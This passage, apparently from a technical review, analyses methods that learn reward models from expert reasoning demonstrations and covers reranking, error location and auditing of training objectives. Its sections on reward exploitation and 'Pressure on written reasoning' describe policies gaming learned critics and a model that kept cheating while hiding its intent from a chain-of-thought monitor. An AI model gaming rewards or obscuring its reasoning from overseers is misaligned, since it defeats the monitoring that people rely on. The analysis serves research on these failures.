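Fanconi and colleagues tested the labels by training Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, with the critic trained on every fifteenth token. They evaluated the critic mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Calibration error is the average gap between the critic's probabilities and the actual share of correct traces.

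| Labels | Pass@1 | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31% | 62% | 8% |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 77% | 22% |
| Adding changed numbers | 58% | 78% | 34% |
| Adding swapped answers | 56% | 84% | 27% |
| Adding flipped operators | 56% | 85% | 31% |

Fanconi and colleagues call the ablation progressive, so the last row probably includes all three corruptions, although they also list the corruptions as alternatives.

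Changing which policy traces count as good raised pass@1 by 25 points, which is the most direct evidence that the source shortcut matters in practice. The corruptions then improved the critic's ranking by 8 points but did not improve the policy, so a critic that ranks traces better does not necessarily give a better training signal.

Fanconi and colleagues also measured how the rewards correlate with correctness and format. The correlation with correctness was 0.18 without answer agreement, 0.47 with it, and 0.54 when the corruptions were added too. The correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in the fully corrupted setting. Some correlation with format is legitimate, since a program that extracts the answer from between two tags fails if the tags are missing. Format is only one aspect of style, and these figures do not cover length or phrasing.

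Calibration got worse as the ranking improved. A critic that gave every trace a probability of 31% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank them, so the low error in the first row doesn't show that the critic was useful. The final critic's calibration error of 31% means that its probabilities are poor estimates of the chance that a trace is correct.

The ablation covers one model and one dataset. People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, so the expert's style may differ unusually strongly from the policy's, making it easier for the reward to track style instead of correctness. The comparison also lacks a score for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point difference comes from improving the model and how much from avoiding damage to it.

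### What "without a verifier" means

Whenever the demonstration is right, comparing a trace's answer with the demonstrated one gives the same label as a verifier would, even if two errors in the trace cancel. Fanconi and colleagues nevertheless describe answer agreement as verifier-free, although in the printed algorithm for R-AIRL they describe the sorting as based on answer correctness. They also used correctness to choose the final checkpoint, keeping the one with the best validation accuracy, as they did for the baselines.

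They defend answer agreement as weak supervision that comes with the demonstrations. It can miss hidden errors and reject partly correct traces, but it does not require anyone to label steps or compare solutions. This is a fair claim about data, but a developer who has the expert's answer and a program that compares answers already has everything needed to train with an outcome reward. If using answer agreement counts as learning from demonstrations alone, then so does rewarding the policy directly for matching the demonstrated answer. Outcome-reward training is therefore the relevant baseline, but the paper mainly compares R-AIRL with SFT.

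The next table gives pass@1 for each. Fanconi and colleagues trained R-AIRL's critic on the last token, every fifteenth token, or all tokens, and the table shows the best of the three.

| Dataset and model | Outcome reward | R-AIRL, best version | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% | 85.8% | 70.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 83.3% | 80.6% | 66.6% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 91.6% | 90.4% | 76.6% |
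| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 50.6% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 48.4% | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 57.1% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 69.3% | 67.4% |

(MMLU-Pro consists of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MedReason of questions from medical examinations.)

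The outcome reward scores higher than R-AIRL in all nine pairs, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. Many of the individual gaps are within the margins of error, but a lead in all nine is unlikely to be chance. The comparison also gives R-AIRL an advantage, because it uses the best of three R-AIRL versions. On average, the outcome reward beats SFT by 8.0 points, compared with 5.1 for R-AIRL.

This is to be expected, because the critic is trained on labels that record whether a trace ends in the expert's answer, so its output estimates those labels. In the version that scores every token, the critic is given only the text so far, and its ideal output is roughly the probability that a trace with this beginning will reach the expert's answer. This resembles the soft label in Math-Shepherd but doesn't require repeated completions. For a finished trace on a training problem, however, the exact label is already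 available, and replacing it with an estimate adds noise.

The estimate can still add information that the label lacks. As in rePIRL, it can rank attempts when all of them fail, and it can score traces for new problems that have no demonstration. Both uses extend an answer check, and neither shows that the critic could have been trained without one.

Wu and colleagues' rePIRL uses answers similarly, sorting the policy's traces by outcome. Removing this sorting reduced accuracy much less than removing answer agreement did in R-AIRL's ablation, probably because rePIRL's policy still received the outcome reward directly. In both cases, accuracy was lower when the labels depended only on who wrote the text.

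### When there is no answer to match

An essay, a legal argument or a poem has no final answer that a program could compare with the expert's. Two good essays on the same question will never be identical, so answer agreement would label every policy essay as bad, and the critic would again learn to separate expert text from policy text. Corrupted copies would still put some expert text among the bad examples. But a program can't damage an argument by flipping an operator, so another model would have to write the flawed version, which would then carry that model's style.

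RARO avoids matching by having its critic identify which answer is the expert's. Cai and colleagues show the critic only the answers, so it can't use the style of the reasoning as a cue. Mathematical answers offer few other stylistic cues, since "15" and "13" hardly differ in style. The critic may still use a writer's preference for fractions over decimals, but to do well it has to work out which answer is correct. RARO's gains on DeepMath therefore show that a critic can learn to favour correct answers without a checking program, though they don't show what happens when the answers themselves have a style.

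Style is much of what makes a poem good, so learning it is not obviously a fault. But it is hard to tell whether the critic learned the parts that matter, because GPT-5 provides the only independent judgment.

One test is to let the trained critic choose among 16 samples from the 7B policy. This improved results considerably on DeepMath. On poetry, GPT-5 preferred the selected poem to the original 25.0% of the time, the same rate as for a single sample, and the average rating rose only from 77.3 to 79.2. The critic's choices thus overlap with correctness in mathematics but only weakly with GPT-5's judgments of poems. The 16 poems may also have been too similar for any judge's selection to improve the results much.

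Cai and colleagues hoped the critic's written explanations would make its standards clear, but they found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from them. The critic could prefer very different answers at different points in training. Some of this instability is expected even from an ideal critic, because the density ratio changes whenever the policy does. So a developer can't read the explanations as a fixed description of what the policy is learning to do.

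The invented findings in Bou and colleagues' grant abstracts are a clearer case of text that resembles real abstracts without being true. Real abstracts report findings, so a reward for resembling them favours reporting findings, whether or not they exist. The task had no correct answer that could have counteracted this.

### Exploiting the reward

Any learned reward is too high for some traces. Training makes high-scoring traces more common, including those whose reward is too high, so the reward becomes a worse measure than it was on the traces the critic learned from. Pan and colleagues note that reward scores can vary substantially when only the surface wording changes. A policy can therefore raise its reward by rephrasing. They treat the biases towards long answers and unfaithful reasoning as results of the same tension between optimizing a stand-in for quality and achieving quality.

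R-AIRL's averaging could let a policy raise its reward by padding a trace. The policy's reward is the mean score of the trace's tokens, and every token gets the same advantage, even when the critic scores each one separately. Suppose a 100-token trace has 99 tokens that score +1 and one false token that scores −5, for a mean of 0.94. Adding 100 tokens of harmless filler at +1 raises the mean to 0.97 without correcting the error. The actual critic might lower the scores of tokens that follow an error, which would limit this effect.

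In R-AIRL's experiments, training on denser rewards was more likely to raise the learned reward without a lasting gain in accuracy. The largest failure was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where pass@1 was 38.4% with a critic trained on all tokens, 85.8% with a critic trained on the last token, and 70.1% with SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to token-level training, which amplifies the critic's misclassifications.

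The critic trained on all tokens had a higher AUROC than the critic trained on the last token (71.4% compared with 69.9%), but it trained a much weaker policy, so choosing by AUROC would have selected the worse critic. The usual training curves can also mislead. Reward rises and the critic's accuracy falls towards 50% when adversarial training succeeds, but the same happens when the policy has learned to fool the critic. Fanconi and colleagues could tell the difference because they also tracked pass@1, which can't be measured on a task without checkable answers.

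Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 show the same problem in different forms. For example, GAD produced overlong responses when the critic was frozen, and the model in Damani and colleagues' experiment produced bug fixes that looked human. Without a replay buffer, the rewards from RARO's critic began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually labeled everything a tie, and learning stopped.

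Intuitor, a 2025 method that rewards a model's own confidence, has no critic for the policy to exploit, but the policy can raise its reward by becoming more certain. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.028 under Intuitor, compared with 0.11 under rePIRL and 0.12 under the outcome reward.

Keeping the critic up to date helps, and R-AIRL does this by updating it three times for every policy update and replaying traces from the 50 most recent batches. Limiting the size of token rewards seems to matter less. In an ablation on Llama3.2-3B, pass@1 stayed between 52% and 58% across six settings, and the setting with no limit tied for best.

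rePIRL's frozen reward model trained a new policy about as well as an answer check did, so policies don't always exploit a learned reward, at least over short runs. But that reward model had learned from traces sorted by outcome, which would make exploitable mistakes less likely. The experiment doesn't show how long the reward would remain reliable under further training, or whether it would be reliable on a task with no answers for sorting the reward model's training traces.

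### Pressure on written reasoning

A reward computed from the written reasoning may affect the reasoning's value as evidence as well as its quality. People who oversee a model can read its reasoning to find out how it reached an answer or why it took an action, but this works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing.

In 2023, process supervision seemed likely to help with this kind of oversight. Lightman and colleagues argued that an outcome reward can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, while rewarding each step trains the model to follow a process that people have endorsed. On this view, scoring the steps should make a model more accurate and easier to understand.

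The later worry is that a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to make it read well without fixing its faults. If a reward penalizes a visible fault, the model can earn the same reward by fixing the fault or by hiding it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a reasoning model on coding tasks when a second model found signs in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. After strong optimization, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

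The two positions are less opposed than they seem. Lightman and colleagues had in mind labels for whether a step is valid, which in mathematics a reader can check from the text, whatever the model was doing internally. But the text is only evidence of a model's intentions, and the model can change that evidence. Scoring steps is therefore safer when the written step is what matters than when people read it to learn about something else, such as the model's intentions.

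OpenAI's stated practice, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders. A grader that never sees the reasoning cannot reward a model for how it reads. Methods that learn from demonstrations differ on this point:

| Method | What the reward reads | Answer matching in training |
|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Reasoning and answer | Yes |
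| rePIRL | Reasoning and answer | Yes |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | Whole response | No |
| GAD | Whole response | No |
| RARO | Answer only | No |
| RAL | Answer only | No |

R-AIRL belongs in the first group even when its critic is trained only on the last token, because the critic reads the whole trace before scoring that token.

In the ideal case, RARO leaves the proportions among traces with the same answer unchanged, so it puts no pressure on the reasoning to look a certain way. If the reward reads the reasoning $z$ as well, the proportions become

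$$\pi^*(z \mid x, a) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x, a)\, e^{r_\phi(x,z,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose half of a model's correct solutions to the pen problem begin with a visible false start, such as "4 + 6", and half are tidy. If tidy solutions score one point more and $\beta = 0.5$, training raises their share from 50% to 88%. The model may have stopped making false starts or only stopped writing them down, and accuracy on the final answer would not distinguish the two.

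Expert demonstrations make this pressure more likely because they often leave out failed attempts, and a critic that uses them as the standard will tend to reward tidiness. The R-AIRL and rePIRL experiments measured accuracy and did not test whether the reasoning became a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answers. Rewarding only the answer does not fully prevent this, because real training is not ideal and a model's habits in writing answers can carry over into its reasoning. A developer can also apply a step-scoring reward only to finished traces and keep it out of training, so that it cannot change what the model learns to write.

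## Choosing among answers and locating errors with the learned reward

Outside training, a learned reward can be used to choose among several attempts at a problem or to find the step where an attempt went wrong. Its errors still matter, because picking the highest-scoring attempt favours attempts that the reward overrates.

### Three ways to choose an answer

Suppose a policy answers the pen problem five times, and the critic gives each trace a probability of being good.

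| Trace | Answer | Critic's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.7 |

Reranking returns trace 1, which has the highest score. Majority voting ignores the critic and also returns 13, by three votes to two. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores $w_i$ of the traces that give each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

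$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

Here 13 gets 1.1 and 15 gets 1.4, so weighted voting returns 15. One badly overrated trace is enough to mislead reranking, but two good traces can outweigh it in a weighted vote.

Weighted voting, unlike reranking, depends on the scores' actual values and not only on their order. Adding 1 to every score in the table would give 13 a total of 4.1 and 15 a total of 3.4, which reverses the result. Demonstrations alone leave such a constant undetermined for each prompt. R-AIRL's critic avoids this problem because its training labels record whether a trace reaches the expert's answer, so its output can be interpreted as a probability.

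Both kinds of voting need answers that a program can match, so only reranking works for an essay or a proof.

### Choosing from sixteen traces

Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem from each policy they had trained with R-AIRL and reranked them with that policy's critic. A trace's score is the average reward of its reasoning tokens, weighted toward later tokens by a discount of 0.95. If the discount applies to every token, a token 60 places from the end counts about 5% as much as the last one, so the score mostly reflects how the critic rates the reasoning once it is nearly complete.

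Reranking beat a random choice from the same 16 traces in 26 of 27 settings, which cover three models, three datasets and three versions of the critic. The median gain was 2.5 points, about the same as the margin of error on each score. The one loss, of 1.0 point, was for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro with a critic trained only on the last token.

Reranking produced its largest gain, 17.4 points, with the Qwen2.5-7B policy that had collapsed on GSM8K when its critic scored every token. Its score rose from 38.4% to 55.7%. The same model trained with a last-token critic gets 85.8% from a single sample and 88.8% with reranking. The gain was therefore large partly because the collapsed policy made so many mistakes that reranking could avoid.

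The critic behind the collapse could still rank traces well. When Fanconi and colleagues applied both critics to 16 samples from the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, the all-token critic raised accuracy by 11.1 points and the last-token critic by 11.3. A critic that is a poor training reward can therefore still be useful for reranking, where it scores each trace once and no policy adapts to its errors.

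### Comparison with voting

A random choice is a weak baseline, because majority voting takes almost no extra computation once the samples exist. Fanconi and colleagues compared the methods on samples from the SFT models, which had not been trained against the critics. The next table shows the gains over a single sample, in percentage points, averaged over three models, two datasets (GSM8K and MMLU-Pro) and the three versions of the critic.

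| Samples | Most probable trace | Majority vote | Reranking | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

With two samples, voting can't settle a disagreement, so nearly all the benefit comes from the critic. Reranking beats majority voting in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and critic with two samples, but in only five with 16. More samples make the vote more reliable and give reranking more chances to pick a wrong trace that the critic overrates.

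Weighted voting is the best method on average for every number of samples, although with two samples it is the same as reranking. With 16 samples, it beats a plain majority vote by 0.8 points. This gain requires training a critic as large as the policy and running it on every trace. The learned reward is therefore most useful when a developer can generate only a few samples.

Choosing traces with the critics worked much better than choosing the trace to which the policy assigns the highest probability, which suggests that the critics' training added something to what the SFT model already encoded. The experiment didn't test a model of the same size without this training as a judge, so it can't separate the benefit of learning the reward from that of the critic's general knowledge.

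Wu and colleagues report a more favourable comparison for rePIRL. They sampled answers to AIME 2024 problems from Qwen3-4B-Base at a temperature of 0.8 and picked the trace with the highest average token reward. This reranking consistently beat majority voting, and its accuracy kept rising as they drew more samples.

Problem difficulty may explain why the two papers disagree. The SFT models in Fanconi and colleagues' comparison got between 47% and 77% of single samples right, so the correct answer was often the most common one. Qwen3-4B-Base solves about 6% of AIME problems per sample. On such problems the correct answer may appear only once or twice, so a vote will miss it, but a good critic can still find it. However, AIME is so small that each additional problem solved raises the score by 3.3 points, so a test on a larger set of hard problems would be more convincing.

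### Transfer to other tasks and models

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether a critic can rerank traces from a different model or for a different kind of problem. They used critics based on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each trained on one of the three datasets, to rerank samples from the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 combinations of critic and target dataset did better than a random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

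Some of these figures look doubtful. For both models, the critic trained on medical questions has exactly the same gain on GSM8K as the critic trained on GSM8K (12.1 and 13.0 points), and the same gain on MMLU-Pro as the critic trained on MMLU-Pro (4.4 and 1.9 points). Four exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence and may be a copying error. The matching figures include the largest gains the paper reports for transfer between tasks. The other critics still show gains of 3.0 to 10.1 points across eight transfers between tasks, which is good evidence that they learned something general.

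Using a critic from a different model did not reduce the gains. On GSM8K, the critics from the two other models gained 12.1 and 13.0 points, compared with 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B's own critic of the same type. But majority voting on 16 samples from the same SFT model, which takes less compute, gained 15.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, a Qwen3-4B critic trained on grade-school arithmetic gained 9.3 points, compared with 7.5 for voting.

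If a critic trained only on arithmetic helps with law or biology, it may be responding to signs of poor reasoning that are common to all subjects, such as contradictions or an unfinished argument. It could also be drawing on what its base model had already learned about those subjects.

### How far to trust the scores

Calibration matters for weighted voting and for any rule that accepts or rejects a trace by its score. The table shows the critics' results, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. AUROC measures how often a correct trace scores higher than a wrong one.

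| Critic trained on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 76.5% | 10.6% |
| Every fifteenth token | 76.0% | 16.2% |
| All tokens | 72.3% | 25.0% |

Calibration error varied widely around the averages, from 2.4% with the critic for Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K to 50.9% with the critic for the same model on MMLU-Pro. A developer could safely reject every trace scored below 0.5 by the first critic, but not by the second.

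AUROC is also an imperfect guide to reranking, because it compares traces from different problems as well as traces for the same one. A critic can get a high AUROC by scoring all traces for easy problems high and all traces for hard ones low, which would not help it choose among 16 attempts at one problem. On MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B's last-token critic had an AUROC of 68.7% but lowered accuracy by 1.0 point in reranking. Its all-token critic had an AUROC of 60.2% and raised accuracy by 1.9 points, although each critic reranked samples from its own policy.

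### Finding the wrong step

To find a mistake, Fanconi and colleagues look for the largest drop in reward between neighbouring tokens. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, the estimated position of the error is

$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \; \max(0,\; r_{t-1} - r_t).$$

Suppose that someone changes a number in a correct trace, so that it reads "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 7 = 15. Answer: 15." A critic might give these rewards to the last part of it:

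| Token | 24 | − | 7 | = | 15 | Answer: 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.1 | 2.0 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 |

The reward drops most, by 3.3, at the 7. It is lowest at the final answer, because the critic scores each token together with everything before it, which now includes a mistake. The largest drop therefore shows where the error first appeared, while the lowest reward falls on a consequence of it.

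Fanconi and colleagues tested this on GSM8K. They took traces in which the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly, changed one operator or number in the reasoning, and left the final answer unchanged. They counted a hit if the estimated error location fell within one token of the change or, in a looser test, within seven. Some critics were trained on every fifteenth token and score whole blocks of 15, so only the looser test applies to them. The figures in brackets are the hit rates expected by chance.

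| Critic's base model | All tokens, within 1 | All tokens, within 7 | Every fifteenth token, within 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The 86.1% in the paper's abstract is only 30.1 points above chance. Guessing succeeds 56.0% of the time, presumably because a short solution contains few blocks of 15 tokens. In the stricter test, which requires locating the error far more precisely, the critic's 65.8% is 53.7 points above chance.

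The critics had trained on the same kinds of corruption that appear in this test. The results therefore show that they can find these kinds of errors in new traces, but not that they would detect other kinds.

Artificial changes also differ from the mistakes that models make. In the example, the rest of the trace is left unchanged, so "24 − 7 = 15" is inconsistent with the text around it. A policy that subtracts wrongly writes "24 − 9 = 13" and then "Answer: 13", which is consistent with its mistake. If the policy misreads the question, every equation it writes may be true.

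An ordinary language model would probably also assign a low probability to the altered token. The log-probability of each token under the SFT model would have been a useful baseline, since it needs no critic. Fanconi and colleagues compare their hit rates only with chance.

The paper illustrates the method on a few traces that contain a model's own mistakes. In one, the reward stays positive through the early steps and falls sharply at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must lie in how the step fits the problem. The critic was not trained on artificial errors of that type. The result is encouraging, but selected examples can't show how often the method works.

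A better test would use mistakes that people have located in ordinary model output. ProcessBench, for example, contains mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step. Fanconi and colleagues report no results on such a test, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether rePIRL's token rewards can locate errors.

Such a test would also have to include solutions without errors. The largest-drop rule flags a position whenever the reward falls in a trace, even if nothing is wrong. Every trace in the GSM8K test contained an error, so the hit rates don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. To avoid false alarms, the method needs a threshold for how large a drop must be, but demonstrations alone don't determine how credit is divided among the steps.

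### Inferring what a model was trained for

All these uses treat the expert demonstrations as examples of good work. The same mathematics can also help inspect a model whose objective is unknown. The model's own outputs then replace the expert demonstrations, and the inferred reward is a hypothesis about what its developers trained it to do.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by fitting a linear function of the original model's internal representation of a text. The fit pushes the score of the trained model's non-toxic output above that of the original model's toxic output, and penalizes pairs in the wrong order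 more heavily.

The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the initial training had gone badly, the smaller model's reward was only about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such low accuracy as a sign of faulty training. But an auditor who saw a 50% score would not know whether the training had failed or the model had learned some other objective.

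The pairs also supply much of the information that the reward is meant to recover. If one side consists of non-toxic texts and the other of toxic ones, a reward that separates them will measure toxicity whatever the trained model was optimizing. The results for the larger model add to this concern. Training lowered its probability of a toxic continuation only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from it was more accurate than the one recovered from the smaller model.

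They also retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. The smaller model's probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward, so the recovered reward was an adequate substitute.

The ambiguity of IRL appeared here too. Among the 60 versions of the smaller model's reward saved during fitting, eight classified texts about equally well but scored them differently, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a drawback for an auditor, who can't tell from the evidence which version describes the model.

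### Measuring the uncertainty

Several of the same researchers addressed this problem a year later. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. The reward is again linear, $R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ is a list of features taken from a language model's representation of the output $o$. The weights $\theta$ start with a broad normal distribution centred on zero. Each pair consists of an output $o^+$ from the trained model and an output $o^-$ from the original model for the same prompt, and updates the distribution through the Bradley-Terry model,

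$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi\big), \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The data arrive in five rounds, and the distribution after one round is the starting point for the next.

The tested models had 70 million to 8 billion parameters and produced outputs of about 20 tokens. The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text more clearly for larger models. In a second test, on helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the trained model's output in 72.5% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

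In both settings the distribution narrowed from round to round, which Bou, Patel and colleagues interpret as a reduction in ambiguity. They add that a distribution that widened would reveal conflicting data or a badly specified reward. But their model hardly allows this. They approximate the distribution by a separate normal distribution for each weight, and the best fit then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,k}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,k-1}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2,$$

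where $\sigma_{j,k}$ is the uncertainty about weight $j$ after round $k$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$. The last term is never negative, so the uncertainty can't grow, even if the new pairs contradict the old ones. A narrow distribution shows that the data favour certain rewards among those the model can express, which may all be wrong.

Their check for unfamiliar inputs has a similar weakness. The uncertainty about a text's reward correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with the text's distance from the training data. But for a linear reward, the variance is $\sum_j \sigma_j^2 \phi_j(o)^2$. Since the features have a mean of zero on the training data, this variance is already a measure of distance. An auditor can use it to flag unusual texts, but it doesn't measure how wrong the reward is.

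The more informative, practical test was to train the original model on the learned rewards. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive fragments that lost the topic. With rewards from later rounds, its outputs stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the original reward. Later rounds had also used up to five times as much data, so the distribution narrowed and the average reward improved at the same time, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

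The method requires outputs that the model produced before the training under investigation, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor with full access to both models can instead compute the log-ratio of their probabilities for a text, without fitting anything. If the training penalized drift from the original model and reached its optimum, this log-ratio equals the reward, up to a scale factor and a constant that depends on the prompt. A fitted reward is more useful when only the outputs are available, or when the auditor wants a simpler description of what changed.

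Discovering an objective that nobody expected is harder. In both papers, the experimenters chose the objective, trained the model for it and then checked whether the inferred reward matched. An auditor would have no true reward to compare with and would have to work out what a weighted sum of a language model's internal features means. The inferred rewards in both papers also score short texts as a whole, so the results don't show whether an auditor could use the approach to distinguish a model trained to reason soundly from one trained only to reach the right answer.
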